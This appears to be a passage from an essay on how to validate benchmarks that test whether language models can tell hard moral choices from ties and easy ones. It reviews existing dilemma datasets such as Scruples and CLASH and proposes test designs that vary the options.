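Psychologists face a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which no outside fact can confirm. They look for several kinds of evidence that a questionnaire has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare language models, and warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low.

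One check is to include choices whose status almost nobody disputes. The choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake should come out as clear, two identical job offers as a tie, and the dilemma of Sartre's student as hard. If they didn't, the questions would be faulty. But these cases are extreme, so correct results on them would be weak evidence that the test works for ordinary choices. The check is also somewhat circular, because philosophers chose their standard hard cases partly by imagining a small improvement to one option. If the public found such a case easy, it would be unclear whether the questionnaire or the philosophers' example was at fault.

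Different methods should also agree. Researchers could compare answers to the three questions with people's own explanations of why they hesitated, or with response sets in which they mark both options as reasonable. Agreement would suggest that the label doesn't depend on how the questions are worded. But the methods could also agree because they all pick up something else, so researchers should check that the labels don't simply reflect how indecisive the respondents are, how much is at stake or how evenly the public is divided.

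Giving people time to reflect provides another kind of evidence. If someone says "neither" because she is hurried or has missed an argument, she should often form a preference after a week to think and a fair statement of both sides. If she still says "neither", even when one option is slightly improved, the label is more credible. But she may give the same answer only because she is stubborn or hasn't thought about it again.

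A changed answer is even harder to interpret. Wang and Chang both think people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, without learning new facts. Sartre's student might decide to join the Free French and afterwards firmly prefer to go. A researcher who required stable answers would delete this choice from the test set, although the set is meant for choices like it. It would help to ask the student whether someone in his position who stayed would be making a mistake. If he says no, he may have committed himself to one option without thinking it better.

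A good label should also predict whether people put off the choice and whether they later regret it. People who find a choice hard should put it off more often than people who see a tie, especially when waiting has a small penalty. They may also regret what they gave up even if the choice turns out well, whereas someone who picked one of two identical job offers lost nothing by turning the other down. Labels that predicted neither deferral nor regret would be of doubtful use.

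But people also defer because they want more information or dislike deciding, and regret depends heavily on luck. If the student's mother dies while he is abroad, he may regret leaving even if leaving was clearly right. Asking about regret before anyone knows the outcome would reduce this problem but not remove it, because people can also feel the loss of something they value after an easy decision.

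### What dilemma benchmarks label

Researchers have built many collections of moral dilemmas for language models, but mostly to answer other questions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations published from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgement with a reference answer. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Only 3 tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information. A labeller needs this ability to distinguish ignorance from a hard choice.

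*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used collection of scenarios. It has 687 with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 "high-ambiguity" ones, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. For the obvious set, the researchers started with 1,142 scenarios written by GPT-4 and discarded duplicates and incoherent examples. Three annotators then judged whether one action was clearly better, and the researchers dropped the scenarios that the annotators found ambiguous.

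Scherrer and colleagues checked the ambiguous scenarios less strictly. They wrote 100 by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 roughly similar ones, and reviewed those themselves for duplicates and incoherence. They report no check by outside annotators in the main text that these scenarios were ambiguous, though outside annotators did confirm that the easy ones were easy.

Scherrer and colleagues expected models to have no clear preference in the ambiguous scenarios, and were surprised when several did. In one scenario, a friend has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work, and the narrator can tell the colleague or keep quiet. Four models strongly favoured telling the colleague. They may have been overconfident about a hard choice, or the choice may not be hard, since many people would probably say that telling the colleague is better. Without human labels for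 the ambiguous scenarios, we can't tell which explanation is right.

The scoring also hid some of the models' reluctance to answer. If a model refused, Scherrer and colleagues instructed it not to say that it could not answer moral questions. If it still gave no valid answer to one form of a question, they recorded a 50 per cent probability for each action, the same score as for a model that picked at random.

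Researchers still use these scenarios. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes the high-ambiguity ones as dilemmas in which both actions break some moral rule. That is a poor definition of a hard choice. Choosing to tell a small lie to save a stranger's life is easy, even though the lie breaks a rule and letting him die perhaps does too.

Other collections check whether a dilemma is realistic or well written, but a dilemma can pass both kinds of check and still have an obvious answer. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) generated dilemmas with GPT-4 and had annotators compare 90 of them with 30 real Reddit posts. *D2VBench* (2026) had two annotators judge whether each scenario presented a clear conflict of values close to daily life, and experts settled any disagreement.

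For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) instead paired 10,000 actions at random, and five crowd workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Nobody would face that choice. But random pairs aren't chosen for their difficulty, so the same method could show how common hard comparisons are if respondents could answer "neither" and also compared slightly improved versions of the actions.

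The same researchers collected 32,766 personal stories from a Reddit forum where readers decide who was in the wrong. Readers could blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. This last option is useful because it distinguishes a lack of facts from a considered judgement. In the judgements the researchers examined, readers asked for more information 2 per cent of the time, blamed nobody 9 per cent of the time and blamed everybody 5 per cent of the time. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses more recent posts from the forum and records how readers split on each one, but keeps only the verdicts for and against the author.

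Lourie and colleagues also separated a model's uncertainty from disagreement between people. A prediction of 50 per cent for an answer could mean that half of the people will choose it, or that everyone will agree but the model can't predict which answer they will choose. They had the model produce two positive numbers, a and b. The predicted share is a / (a + b), and a larger total means less uncertainty about that share. With a = b = 50, the model predicts a nearly even split. With a = b = 0.1, it still predicts 50 per cent on average, but also that almost everyone will choose the same answer. This improves on a single probability, but it doesn't show whether people who split evenly were sure of their answers or found the choice hard.

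Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, came closer to isolating hardness. They collected 345 long dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, and wrote 11 character descriptions for each. The labeller answers "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" to whether the character would find a particular action acceptable. In one dilemma, a psychiatrist is considering whether to train in hormone therapy, which would help transgender patients who lack local care but might make them less open with him. The correct answer is "yes" if the character puts access to care first, and "ambiguous" if the character values access and patients' trust equally.

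Each question concerns one character, so the label can't come from disagreement between people with different values. The benchmark also distinguishes indecision from discomfort, since some characters have a clear priority but feel uneasy about acting on it. These cases are another reason not to use regret as a sign of hardness.

Three students who did not know the intended answers labelled the dataset with an average kappa of 0.985. This is very high for a moral question, probably because the descriptions include how the character weighs the values. The students had to understand the description, not work out whether the choice was hard. Models did poorly even at this, with GPT-5 identifying only 24 per cent of the ambiguous cases.

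The dataset still doesn't separate incommensurability from a tie. Someone who values two things equally may regard the options as exactly equal or may be unable to rank them. A small improvement to one option, such as a slightly shorter training course, should settle the psychiatrist's decision only if she regards the options as equal. Lee and colleagues could extend their dataset by adding such an improvement and describing how the character responds to it. That would test whether a model can distinguish the two cases, but not whether it can identify hard choices without a description of how someone weighs the options.

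The kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues let participants express indecision but gave them no way to answer that the options were incommensurable. A test could instead ignore the verdict and grade the reasoning, as *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does with detailed scoring guides. Good reasoning about a hard choice should mention what matters on each side, but a model could list all of it and still wrongly conclude that the options are tied.

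### Changing the choice and watching the label

Haas and co-authors proposed a more promising design in a roadmap for testing moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service at the university of co-author and philosopher Joshua May, summarises their argument. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. A model can perform well on a familiar dilemma by repeating what people have written about it, so they recommend questions that the model cannot have seen, and variations in which some changes are morally relevant and others are not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

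Their proposal is about moral competence in general, but it suits hard choices well because the small improvement test already works by changing an option. Suppose a small town can afford either a mobile library or a swimming teacher, and people who know the facts find neither better. A researcher could write four versions of this choice.

| Version | Correct label if the original choice is hard | Correct label if it is a tie |
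|---|---|---|
| Original | Neither is better | Neither is better |
| The library gets 20 more books | Neither is better | The library is better |
| The library also offers free daily tutoring | The library is better | The library is better |
| The council votes on Tuesday instead of Monday | Neither is better | Neither is better |

A model that calls every conflict of values hard will fail the version in which the library offers daily tutoring. One that treats every hard choice as a tie will fail the version in which the library gets 20 more books. A model that guesses at random between "library", "teacher" and "neither" has a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four versions right. People would still need to answer every version, because nobody can know in advance that 20 books are too few to settle the choice or that daily tutoring is enough.

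The roadmap also recommends varying the wording and format of questions, since a model may give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. If a model labels a choice as hard only when the prompt offers "neither" as an answer, the label might reflect the list of answers more than the choice itself.

Moral views differ between cultures, and Haas and co-authors suggest, according to UAB Reporter, that testing may eventually need a global effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. Hardness labels could also need to be separate. Leaving an elderly parent to take a job abroad might be a hard choice for most people in one country and a clear mistake to most people in another. If the label records what people find hard, both results can be correct, and the test set should state which population each label describes. If hardness is a fact about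 the options, the researcher has to ask whether one population is mistaken or whether leaving a parent means something different in the two countries, and more answers to the same three questions would not settle that.
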